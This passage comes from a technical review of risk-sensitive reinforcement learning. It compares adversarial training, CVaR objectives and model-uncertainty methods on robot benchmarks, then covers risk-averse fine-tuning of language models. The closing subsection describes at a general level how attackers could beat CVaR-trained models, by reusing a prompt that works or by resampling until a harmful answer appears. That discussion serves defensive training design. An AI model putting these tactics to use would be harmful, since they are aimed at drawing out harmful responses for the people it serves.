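where R(s) measures how far the robot has passed certain danger thresholds. For the walker, R(s) grows when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, tilts from upright, or moves faster than 2. Designers set the thresholds by hand for each robot, and training adjusts the weights of the different dangers. RACER also penalises large disagreements between the two critics.

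This has little to do with CVaR as an objective, since R(s) depends on the robot's posture and not on the distribution of returns. But the static CVaR adversary is partly similar, because after it makes an unlikely bad event happen, it has less budget left to make things worse.

The table shows average returns on four simulated robots, plus or minus one standard deviation over five training runs. Each policy faced a new adversary trained against it. QARL, the method that RACER builds on, gradually strengthens its adversary by making the adversary's choices less random.

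| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cartpole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest average on every robot, but with only five runs its lead over QARL could be chance. On the walker, where the evidence is strongest, the gap is about one and a half standard errors. In tests with altered mass and friction, RACER fell below QARL on all four robots when the penalty on critic disagreement was ten times larger, but rose above QARL again when the penalty was a hundred times larger. This reversal looks more like noise than a real effect of the penalty, which is another reason to be cautious about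 RACER's lead.

Plain RARL does better here than its critics might suggest. On the walker, it scored 258 under attack, about the same as the 261 an ordinary SAC agent scored without one.

### The same protection without an adversary

The most direct comparison comes from Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RAMU, assumes a probability distribution over transition models for every state and action. At each step it averages over chance within a model and applies a coherent risk measure ρ across models:

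Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × ρ over p of E[Q(s′, a′) | p],

where p is a transition model. This is the structure of Wang and Zhou's objective, but the designers choose the distribution instead of learning it from data. The agent also has to keep its expected total cost within a limit B, and RAMU estimates that cost with the same pessimism.

The equivalence theorem says that this problem is the same as

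max over π of min over β of E over p from β of [expected return under p],

subject to: max over β of E over p from β of [expected cost under p] ≤ B.

Here β is an altered distribution over models, and the risk measure determines which alterations are allowed. One adversary chooses a distribution to lower the return, and another separately chooses one to raise the cost.

The proof uses the dual representation to write ρ in the equation for Q as a minimum over altered distributions at each state and action. The set of alterations is rectangular, so the choices in different states combine into one distribution for the whole problem. As in Osogami's result for nested CVaR, the limit on how much the adversary can alter the distribution resets at every step.

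The program never has to find this adversary. It takes an observed transition from s to s′ and produces five variations of it,

s + (s′ − s)(1 + x),

where x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each coordinate of the state. It estimates the value of each variation, sorts the five values and takes a weighted average. With the Wang distortion used in the main tests (η = −0.75 in the convention used earlier), the worst variation gets a weight of 0.46 and the best 0.06. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary reinforcement learning.

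This shortcut differs slightly from the objective in the theorem. All five variations come from the same observed next state, so the program applies the risk measure before it averages over possible next states. For a coherent risk measure, this can lower the estimate but never raise it, so the agent may be more cautious than intended when transitions are random.

Queeney and Benosman trained agents on five tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with a two-legged and a four-legged robot. An episode had 1,000 steps. Each step could incur a cost of 1, for example when a joint moved too fast, and the limit on an episode's total cost was 100. The agents trained for a million steps, with five runs per task. Queeney and Benosman then tested them with pole lengths from 0.75 to 1.25 (normally 1), torso lengths from 0.1 to 0.5 (normally 0.3) for the two-legged robot, and torso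 densities from 500 to 1,500 (normally 1,000) for the four-legged robot.

The adversarial method in the comparison replaced the agent's action with an adversary's in 5% of training steps, and the adversary tried to maximise cost. This method is not RARL. Domain randomisation trains on many simulators and maximises the average return. One version varied the same parameter as the tests, over half the test range, and the other varied a different parameter, such as friction. In the table, return and cost are relative to the standard safe method, which ignores model error.

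| Method | Policies within the cost limit | Return | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard safe method | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, mean over models | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, other parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The risk measure and the adversary performed about equally well. Adversarial training was slightly safer overall and safer on the four-legged robot, while RAMU was safer on the other three tasks and earned slightly more reward. With five runs per task, a difference of two percentage points means little. The comparison may also favour RAMU somewhat, because the paper reports tests of several sizes of variation for RAMU but only one intervention rate for the adversary.

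Most of RAMU's improvement came from the variations, which raised the share of safe policies from 51% to 74% even without risk aversion. Adding the risk measure raised it to 80%. Domain randomisation earned the highest return when the designers guessed the right parameter, but gave almost no protection when they guessed wrong.

Han and colleagues made a related comparison on a small inventory problem. Their algorithm, which used CVaR as the outer risk measure over models, did better in altered test environments than distributionally robust reinforcement learning, which plans for the worst distribution in a set. They limit this conclusion to alterations of the size they tested.

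| | RARL | ACReL | Static CVaR gradient | RAMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What can change | Anything the adversary may push or alter | Probabilities of possible transitions | Probabilities of possible trajectories | Transitions, within the designers' distribution |
| Tuning parameter | Force limit | Budget η = 1/α | α | Size of the variations and the risk measure |
| Access needed in training | Power to disturb the robot | Power to read and change transition probabilities | Ordinary episodes | Data from one ordinary environment |
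| Stability | Depends on keeping the players evenly matched | Two learners, but few failures on a small grid | One learner, but few useful episodes at low α | One learner with ordinary updates |
| Guarantee | None in terms of probability | Near-optimal CVaR, for deterministic policies and a best-responding adversary | Mean return under any model within a budget of 1/α | Worst altered distribution over models, if learning is exact |

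Training a learned adversary as a second agent also roughly doubles the computation, according to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), which studies adversaries that falsify an agent's observations. Deliberate attacks during training can also be dangerous on a physical robot, which is one reason Queeney and Benosman wanted to avoid them.

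### Failures that have probability zero

The strongest reason to use a learned adversary is that it can cause failures that have zero probability in the training model. If the old bridge on SLOW's route always holds in the designers' model, a CVaR agent will take it at any α. An adversary that can weaken the bridge will collapse it early in training, and the agent will learn to avoid it. An adversary's pushes also supply the variation that CVaR needs and a nearly deterministic simulator lacks. Pinto and colleagues suggest also letting the adversary change the friction or the robot's mass in the middle of an episode.

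RAMU falls between the two. Its variations can produce states that never occur in the simulator, but only by making an observed movement up to 20% larger or smaller, so a bridge that never moves in the data will not collapse in any of them.

An adversary can only use the powers its designers thought to give it. One that can only push a robot's feet won't reveal what happens when a sensor fails. It also doesn't show how much weight a failure should get, since it would collapse a sound bridge as readily as a rotten one. Designers could therefore use an adversary to search for failures, give each one a plausible probability in the simulator, and then train on CVaR. The agent would avoid the bridge if a collapse was reasonably likely and cross it if the risk was negligible.

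Adversaries can also test finished policies, including risk-averse ones, but a single attacker is a weak test. Andam and colleagues found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce a poor one against another, so an agent can look robust only because nobody tuned the attack for it. They used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. Their attackers falsified observations, but the same problem could affect attackers that apply forces, which both RARL and RACER used in their robustness tests.

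## How should the risk level be chosen, and does more caution always help?

Designers can use the budgeted adversary to choose α. They estimate the largest factor η by which their model might underestimate the probability of any trajectory, and set α to 1/η. The CVaR calculated from the model is then a lower bound on the policy's true expected return, by the proposition of Chow and colleagues.

The rule works well for a single rare event. Suppose the earlier robot, which could crash at any of 100 steps, has a modelled crash probability of 0.001 per step, but the true probability could be as high as 0.005. No trajectory contains more than one crash, so the model understates a trajectory's probability by a factor of at most 5, and α = 0.2 is low enough.

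Errors that repeat are much harder to cover. If every transition could be 1.05 times as likely as the model predicts, a trajectory of 100 steps could be 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 times as likely, so covering the error requires an α of about 0.0076. With 1,000 steps, α would have to be below 10⁻²¹.

Such a low α gives far more protection than the error calls for. Take the agent that loses 1 with probability 0.1 at each of 100 steps, and suppose the true probability is 0.105. The mean return is then −10.5 instead of −10. The factor of 131 applies only to an episode with 100 losses, which practically never happens, but CVaR lets the adversary use that factor on every bad episode. Other risk measures can cover the same error with much less pessimism:

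| Measure | Level that covers the error | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static CVaR | α = 0.0076 | about −19 |
| Nested CVaR | α = 0.952 | −10.5 |
| EVaR | α = 0.986 | −10.5 |

Nested CVaR needs a budget of just 1.05 because the budget resets at every step. EVaR limits the KL divergence, which is about 0.000137 per step and 0.0137 over the episode, so α is exp(−0.0137). Designers who expect small repeated errors would therefore do better to change the risk measure before lowering α.

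Finding the factor also takes a lot of data. To estimate a slip probability of 10% with a standard error of one-twentieth of its value, designers need 3,600 observations. For a one-in-a-thousand event, the same relative precision requires about 400,000. Even a perfectly accurate model would not show how much the owner minds bad luck, which is partly why Liu and colleagues argue that no single level suits every application.

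### When more caution makes things worse

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, found that choosing a very cautious risk level to be safe, when the right level is unclear, can backfire. They study an attacker who falsifies what the agent observes without changing the real state. For each trained policy, they calculate a certified lower bound, a score the policy should stay above under any attack up to size ε.

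The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy acts. A small shift by the attacker then has a limited effect, because it changes the probability of any event by at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The program runs many episodes without an attack, then calculates how low the score could go if an adversary moved that much probability between outcomes. This is the kind of adversary that corresponds to TVaR.

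Li and colleagues trained policies at several values of β and scored each policy using the entropic objective at several others. In a simulated lunar lander, the bound on the score improved as the training β rose from 0.3 to 0.7 (the paper writes β with a minus sign), then fell at 0.8. The risk-averse policies generally had higher bounds than a risk-neutral one, especially against large attacks, even when the test score was the plain mean. Results for balancing a pole on a cart were similar.

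A machine replacement task suggests a reason. A machine wears out, and the agent can repair it early at a cost of 2 or wait until it fails and pay 5. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear reaches some threshold. Risk aversion lowers the threshold, so the agent is more likely to repair a badly worn machine even if the sensor understates the wear. With too much risk aversion, the agent repairs machines that are still in good condition, and the bound fell again at β = 0.8. (The printed transition formula stops one level short of failure, so the machine could never fail. The simulations presumably did not have this error.)

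The bounds assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. Li and colleagues adopt this as an assumption for their own setting, though they cite earlier work by Kumar and colleagues showing that an attacker with one overall budget can be treated as using it all at the start.

Each curve shows one trained policy, so a drop at a single value of β could come from an unlucky training run, although the same drop in three tasks makes that less likely. The lander tests also include attacks up to size 1, which is very large for the method. With σ = 0.05, an attack of size 0.2 already lets the adversary move 95% of the probability. Over most of the tested range, the bound mainly reflects the policy's worst returns, which gives risk-averse policies an advantage.

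### Ten scoring rules on the same data

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) compares rules for scoring actions in an agent that learns from recorded data. In each state, one network proposes several actions, another predicts the return distribution of each, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The researchers changed only the rule that turns a distribution into a score. The table gives percentage success rates in two mazes, averaged over five training runs.

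| Scoring rule | Maze with random teleporters | Maze with noisy exploratory data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 38 ± 7 | 84 ± 2 |
| CVaR | 54 ± 16 | 2 ± 1 |
| CPW | 37 ± 5 | 87 ± 4 |
| Norm (favours middle quantiles) | 36 ± 9 | 84 ± 8 |
| Wang | 40 ± 10 | 86 ± 2 |
| Entropic | 44 ± 16 | 86 ± 4 |
| Sharpe ratio (mean ÷ spread) | 25 ± 11 | 64 ± 27 |
| Sortino ratio (mean ÷ downward spread) | 30 ± 8 | 70 ± 8 |
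| Mean minus variance | 46 ± 8 | 85 ± 4 |
| Kang and Kwon's rule | 71 ± 7 | 93 ± 3 |

CVaR helped in the maze with teleporters, where outcomes are random, but succeeded only 2% of the time in the other maze. Kang and Kwon tried several risk levels for each maze and reported the best. CVaR at α = 1 is the mean, and optimizing the mean succeeded 84% of the time in the second maze, so their search probably left out levels close to 1. The 2% result shows that the levels they tried were too low for this maze, not that every CVaR objective would fail there.

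Kang and Kwon call CVaR overly conservative, but the agent may also have been unable to tell good actions from bad ones. Suppose a failed attempt returns −200 and a successful one returns −100. Action A succeeds 30% of the time and action B 10%. At α = 0.5 both actions have a CVaR of −200, so the agent has no reason to prefer A, which is blindness to success again, now in the choice of single actions. At α = 0.9, A's CVaR is −178 and B's is still −200.

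Kang and Kwon's own rule also fails when it is too cautious. It closely resembles the power distortion, and its setting δ has roughly the effect of scoring an action by the lowest of δ + 1 independent returns. These are success rates on one task in each of three mazes:

| Maze | δ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giant, four-legged robot | 44 | 54 | 58 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
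| Large, exploratory data | 82 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Large, humanoid robot | 78 | 82 | 87 | 83 | 82 | 83 | 85 |

A setting of 2 was best in all three, but the teleporter maze needed 7. The formula may partly explain the collapse to zero. It gives no weight to the highest possible outcome for any δ above 0, so at δ = 2 it would score FAST as 0, while the exact power distortion gives 72.9. Kang and Kwon found that this made almost no difference in the teleporter maze, but they did not report checking it in the maze where the collapse occurred.

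Lowering the risk level α does not always hurt. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) tests a planner that cannot observe the state directly and applies CVaR to the cost of each step. In a simulated game of laser tag, the planner's tail cost stayed at about 20 for every α from 0.5 down to 0.01, while a risk-neutral planner's rose from 14.6 at α = 1 to 167.1 at α = 0.01. The test used the same α for planning and scoring, so it shows how well the planner controlled the tail but not how much average performance it gave up.

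### Three causes of decline

A policy trained at a lower α can do worse for three reasons:

- **Over-caution.** The policy is the best one for its α, but that α is too low for the conditions in which it is tested.
- **Poor tail estimates.** A better policy exists for that α, but training misses it because the estimates of the worst returns are too noisy.
- **Failed exploration.** The agent never tried the behaviour it needed to learn.

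In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) found that a risk-averse agent in a version of the Guarded Maze took neither the short route nor the safe long one when the guard rarely appeared. They suggest that it overestimated the cost of the long route and so never explored it properly. Their method, ORAC, collects data with a separate policy based on the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible tail cost, both estimated from how much several critics disagree. The final policy is still trained to be risk-averse, and it found the long route.

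An experiment could separate the causes in three steps:

1. Run every trained policy for many new episodes in the training environment and estimate its CVaR at each training level. If the policy trained at α = 0.1 has a lower CVaR at 0.1 than another policy, training has failed, and over-caution is not the main problem. On a small task, researchers can compare it with the exact optimum instead.
2. If training failed, keep the objective and the data but improve the tail estimates. If the policy recovers, as it did in the maze with Luo and Delage's quantile gradient, the estimates were to blame.
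3. If that doesn't help, add episodes that show the missing behaviour, or collect data with a more adventurous policy. If the policy recovers now, exploration was to blame.

QR-SRM trained for CVaR on the windy lunar lander fails the first step, so over-caution cannot explain its poor tail returns. Every rule in Kang and Kwon's comparison learned from the same recorded data, so failed exploration cannot explain the results. Li and colleagues tested their lander policies only at β up to 0.6, so we cannot tell from their results whether the policy trained at 0.8 was over-cautious or badly trained.

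### The price of a small α

Some of the difficulty of learning at a low α is unavoidable. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, measure it by regret, which adds up how far the CVaR of the agent's policy falls below the best possible CVaR in each episode. For returns between 0 and 1 and α below 0.5, they prove that every algorithm has some task on which its expected regret over K episodes is at least proportional to

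√(SAK/α),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The average shortfall per episode is then proportional to √(SA/(αK)). Dividing α by ten therefore means ten times as many episodes for the same average shortfall.

The proof compares two actions that return 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. One fails with probability α and the other with probability α − ε, so their CVaRs at level α are 0 and ε/α. An agent needs about α/ε² tries to tell them apart. At α = 0.1, a CVaR difference of 0.1 corresponds to failure rates of 10% and 9%, and the agent needs about 1,000 tries. At α = 0.01, the same difference corresponds to failure rates of 1% and 0.9%, and the agent needs about 10,000.

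Wang and colleagues also designed an algorithm that matches this bound, apart from logarithmic factors, when returns vary continuously. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) proves that the main term of the algorithm's regret is just as good for any distribution of returns. However, the remaining terms grow as 1/α, and the main term dominates only after roughly S²A²H⁴/α² episodes, for S states, A actions and H steps. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.1, that is 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

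*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) shows that the number of samples required for nested CVaR grows at least as fast as 1/α. In the worst-case limit, the number depends instead on the probability of the rarest transition. The agent then has to learn only which transitions are possible, not how often they happen.

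### Choosing a level in practice

The most direct method is to train policies at several risk levels and test each one in altered environments, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did by varying the hopper's mass and friction. Designers should decide in advance how to score the tests and keep some altered environments for a final test, because the setting that scores best out of many will look better than it is. They need about 1,200 test episodes per policy to tell a crash rate of 1% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence.

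A mixture of the mean and CVaR is less sensitive to a badly chosen α:

(1 − λ) × E[Z] + λ × CVaR_α(Z), with λ between 0 and 1.

The mixture can also be interpreted in terms of model error. The adversary can multiply an outcome's probability by no less than 1 − λ and no more than 1 − λ + λ/α. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, these limits are 0.5 and 3, so the mixture suits designers who believe that no trajectory is less than half, or more than three times, as likely as their model predicts. Unlike CVaR's adversary, this one cannot remove good outcomes completely, so they still influence training. Wang and colleagues extend their method for long-run CVaR to such mixtures. Their condition on the transition probabilities stays the same, but the best actions may change.

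The owner can also set a floor on CVaR, as in the constrained problem described earlier, and maximise the mean. At α = 0.2, FAST has a CVaR of 50, so a floor of 40 allows the short cut and a floor of 60 rules it out. McCarthy and colleagues instead limit a separate safety cost, averaged over its worst fraction α. An owner may find it easier to state a tolerable cost than a value of λ, and the agent has no reason to become more cautious once it meets the limit. But the limit may be impossible to meet, and it excludes a policy that narrowly misses it even if that policy's mean is much higher. The owner still has to choose α.

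### Training at one level and testing at another

If the model were exact and training found the best policy, the right training α would be the level the owner cares about. When the model is wrong, a different α can do better. Suppose the owner cares only about the mean, and the shortcut really fails 35% of the time instead of the model's 10%. An agent trained at α = 1 chooses FAST and earns 65 on average, while one trained at α = 0.25 chooses SLOW and earns 70.

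The same reasoning applies to an owner who cares about the tail. If the model may understate the probability of a trajectory by a factor of up to η, the lowest possible true CVaR at the owner's level is the model's CVaR at

α for training = (α for evaluation)/η.

This holds because the two adversaries' limits multiply. One can make a trajectory up to η times as likely through model error, and the other can multiply its weight by up to 1/α through the owner's caution. For example, an owner who cares about the worst half of trips and thinks failures could be twice as common as predicted should train at α = 0.25. The model's CVaR for FAST at that level is 60, which is also FAST's true CVaR at α = 0.5 if failures happen 20% of the time.

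Problems with learning can make a higher training level work better, as may have happened with O-RAAC on the HalfCheetah data. Designers can therefore start from the level given by the formula, also train at a few higher levels, and compare all the policies at the level the owner cares about.

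## Have these objectives been used to train language models?

Researchers have trained language models with risk-sensitive objectives in two opposite ways. Some train a model to avoid its worst responses, while others reward its best ones so that it keeps exploring hard problems. Most published experiments use small models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it receives a prompt and generates a response. A second network, the reward model, scores the response after being trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Training subtracts a penalty from this score when the language model moves away from its starting version, called the reference model.

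### What is random?

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the environment has no randomness after the prompt arrives. A low reward can come from a difficult prompt or from an unlucky choice of tokens.

CVaR can be taken over prompts, to protect people whose requests the model handles badly, or over the responses to one prompt, to protect against a rare bad sample. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the model always scores 10 on one and 0 on the other. Taking the CVaR for each prompt and then averaging gives 5 at every α, because each prompt's score never varies. Pooling the scores from both prompts before taking the CVaR gives 0 at α = 0.5.

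The reward model's error differs from chance because the same response gets the same wrong score every time. If the reward model overrates a harmful response, that response looks like a good episode, and CVaR over episodes ignores it. CVaR can help only if designers have several plausible reward models and give extra weight to those that score the policy lowest. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead minimises the largest regret possible when the true rewards for a prompt can differ from the predicted ones by a limited amount. In one version, the method compares responses after deducting an amount that grows with the probability the policy already gives each one, which discourages the policy from relying on a single response that may be overrated.

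### Training on the worst completions

Chaudhary and colleagues' method, RA-RLHF, generates completions for a batch of prompts and updates the model using only those with the lowest returns, pooled across prompts and samples. To avoid blindness to success, it starts from a model fine-tuned on positive text and lowers α gradually, as Greenberg and colleagues do.

In one task, GPT-2 had to complete film reviews positively. In the other two, it had to continue online text without being toxic. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic test prompts, and higher scores are better. Quark is an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behaviour.

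| Model | Film reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuned on positive text | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

RA-RLHF did best on all three. Over three training runs, its lead over ordinary RLHF was about two standard errors on film reviews and much clearer on toxicity. But these are average scores on hard prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst response would be if one prompt were sampled many times.

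Risk-averse training slightly reduced fluency. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for RLHF. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 improved the film-review score from 1.57 to 1.76 over the whole test sample, but raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

Very rare bad responses may never appear in a batch, so *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) samples low-reward text more often.

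### A penalty that can cancel the caution

Liu and colleagues, who trained the adjustable language model described earlier, take the CVaR for each prompt separately. They apply it to the reward after subtracting the penalty:

G = r − c log(π/π_ref),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities of the response under the trained and reference models, and c sets the size of the penalty. Putting the penalty inside the CVaR has a consequence that the paper does not discuss. The policy with the highest mean G is

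π = π_ref × exp(r/c)/M,

where M makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the formula for G gives c log M for every response. Since G never varies, its CVaR equals its mean at every α. No policy can have a CVaR above its mean, or a mean above c log M, so this one policy is optimal at every risk level.

For example, suppose a harmful response earns a reward of 0, a safe one earns 1, the reference model is harmful 10% of the time, and c = 1. The policy with the highest mean G is harmful 3.9% of the time. Under this policy, both responses have a G of 0.93, because the harmful one earns a bonus for being rarer than in the reference model, so lowering α doesn't change which policy is best. If the designer instead took the CVaR of the reward alone and then subtracted the average penalty, the best policy at α = 0.1 would be harmful only about five times in a million.

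In practice, α did affect Liu and colleagues' results. On the harmlessness task, a policy trained at α = 0.1 had a CVaR of 8.48 at test level 0.2, while one trained at α = 0.9 had 5.57. The proof assumes a network that can represent any policy and training that finds the optimum, so α can still influence which responses improve most when the network is small and training is limited.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, reach a related conclusion for a different kind of training, in which a model learns to write responses that people would prefer to an opponent's. Risk aversion over prompts or sampled responses affects only how training proceeds, not the solution for each prompt. They therefore concentrate on risk aversion over the opponent's responses, which does change the solution. They report better safety win rates with no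 statistically significant drop in how often people's preferences favour the model.

Someone could also misuse an adjustable α by raising it to make the model less careful. Liu and colleagues recommend limiting its range in high-stakes uses and recording which settings people choose.

### Other targets for caution

The earlier method Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness while limiting average harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of harm with the reference model's. Its method, RAD, adds up the improvements at every quantile and requires the total to reach a set level. Designers can make RAD focus on the tail, as CVaR does, by weighting the quantiles.

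The weights matter because the total counts improvements but ignores declines. If the reference model always has a harmlessness score of −1, and a new model scores 0 in 90% of responses and −10 in the rest, the total improvement is 0.9. That is close to the 1.0 of a model that always scores 0, although the worst tenth of responses has become ten times as bad. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the improvement would be 0. Chittepu and colleagues report that RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not in the training data.

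Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, guard against drift from the reference model. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. Their method, Ra-DPO, follows the step-by-step approach of nested risk, measuring drift at each token with CVaR or the entropic measure instead of the average. It generally predicted people's preferences as well as or better than a similar risk-neutral method, with less drift. Limiting drift does not directly protect against harmful text, because a response can be harmful without differing from what the reference model would write.

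In a test of response quality, one version of Ra-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 44.7% for ordinary DPO. The judge was a 12-billion-parameter model from 2023. The paper's dialogue models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, so a judge that rates one of them above GPT-4 Turbo is probably a poor measure of quality.

### Two ways to emphasise hard problems

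For mathematics, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Training can also make the answers too similar, so the model stops finding new solutions.

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the lower tail. It combines questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle by its number of correct answers. Bundles in the lowest 20% get extra weight, the middle 60% get normal weight, and the top 20% get none. As with the CVaR gradient, the update makes answers from weaker bundles less likely and never directly reinforces answers from the best bundles. This helps keep the answers varied.

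A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.7% correct on the first attempt across six difficult mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, the best alternative. The largest gain over DAPO was on AIME 2024, at 33.3% against 26.6%, but that is a difference of only two questions out of 30.

Bundling does not teach the model anything about questions it never solves. The wrong answers to such a question get nonzero updates, but these depend only on how the other four questions went, so they cancel out on average.

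Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, emphasise the upper tail of the answers to each question. Their method, RS-GRPO, reverses the sign of the entropic objective:

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)], with β > 0.

As β grows, this objective moves from the mean reward towards the maximum. If one answer out of 16 is correct, GRPO without its usual rescaling gives that answer a weight of 0.94 in the update, while RS-GRPO at β = 2 gives it 2.14. If 15 are correct, RS-GRPO gives the one mistake a weight of −0.43 instead of −0.94. RS-GRPO therefore gives more weight to rare successes on hard questions and less to rare mistakes on easy ones. If no answer is correct, both methods give every answer a weight of zero.

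The table gives the average percentage of questions solved on six mathematics benchmarks, in one attempt and at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7; 30.5 | 21.4; 37.5 | 21.3; 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9; 28.7 | 26.6; 45.3 | 28.6; 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.8; 38.4 | 27.7; 48.1 | 30.3; 53.1 |

RS-GRPO mainly helped the models find at least one correct answer among many attempts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 8% of questions were never solved under GRPO but sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, while 3% went the other way. But another 3% were always solved under GRPO and only usually solved under RS-GRPO, against 1% in the opposite direction. With hundreds of attempts, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B still did no better than before training. Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2 because higher values slowed the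 growth of the average reward.

Ren and colleagues also tried a risk-seeking version of their method. It raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 52% to only 54%, compared with 56% for the risk-averse version, and the variety of answers fell sharply. This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' results, because the two methods rank different things. Ren's ranks bundles of questions, and the top bundles mostly contain questions that the model already answers well. Jiang's ranks answers to the same question, and the best answers to a hard question are the rare successes that the model needs to learn from. A method can therefore give more weight to hard questions by being risk-averse when it ranks bundles, or by being risk-seeking when it ranks answers to the same question.

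### Which prompts does CVaR cover?

Horwitz and colleagues describe CVaR over prompts as an adversarial reweighting of the prompt distribution. If 1% of training prompts ask for dangerous help, an adversary at α = 0.1 can raise their share to 10%. The pooled CVaR is therefore a lower bound on the model's average reward if such requests become up to ten times as common. This assumes that the prompts stay the same and the reward model is right. Averaging separate CVaRs for each prompt, as Liu and colleagues do, gives no such bound, because every prompt keeps its original weight.

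The equivalence implies that CVaR gives no guarantee for attack prompts absent from the training distribution, since reweighting leaves their probability at zero. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) aims to protect against any distribution within a set distance of the training one, but its algorithm also works by reweighting the examples in each batch. A model may still resist new attacks because they resemble prompts it was trained on, as RAD's HarmBench results suggest, but that resistance comes from the network's generalisation rather than the risk measure.

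Even if an attack appears in training, attackers can use it more often than CVaR accounts for. Someone who finds a prompt that works can send it every time. If that prompt makes up one in 100,000 training prompts, covering this increase would require α = 0.00001, which is far too low for ordinary batches. Attackers can also repeat a prompt until they get a bad response. If each response has a 0.001 probability of being harmful, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one harmful response about 63% of the time. Designers who expect deliberate attacks therefore need to search for them and add them to the training prompts at a much higher rate than ordinary users would send them.
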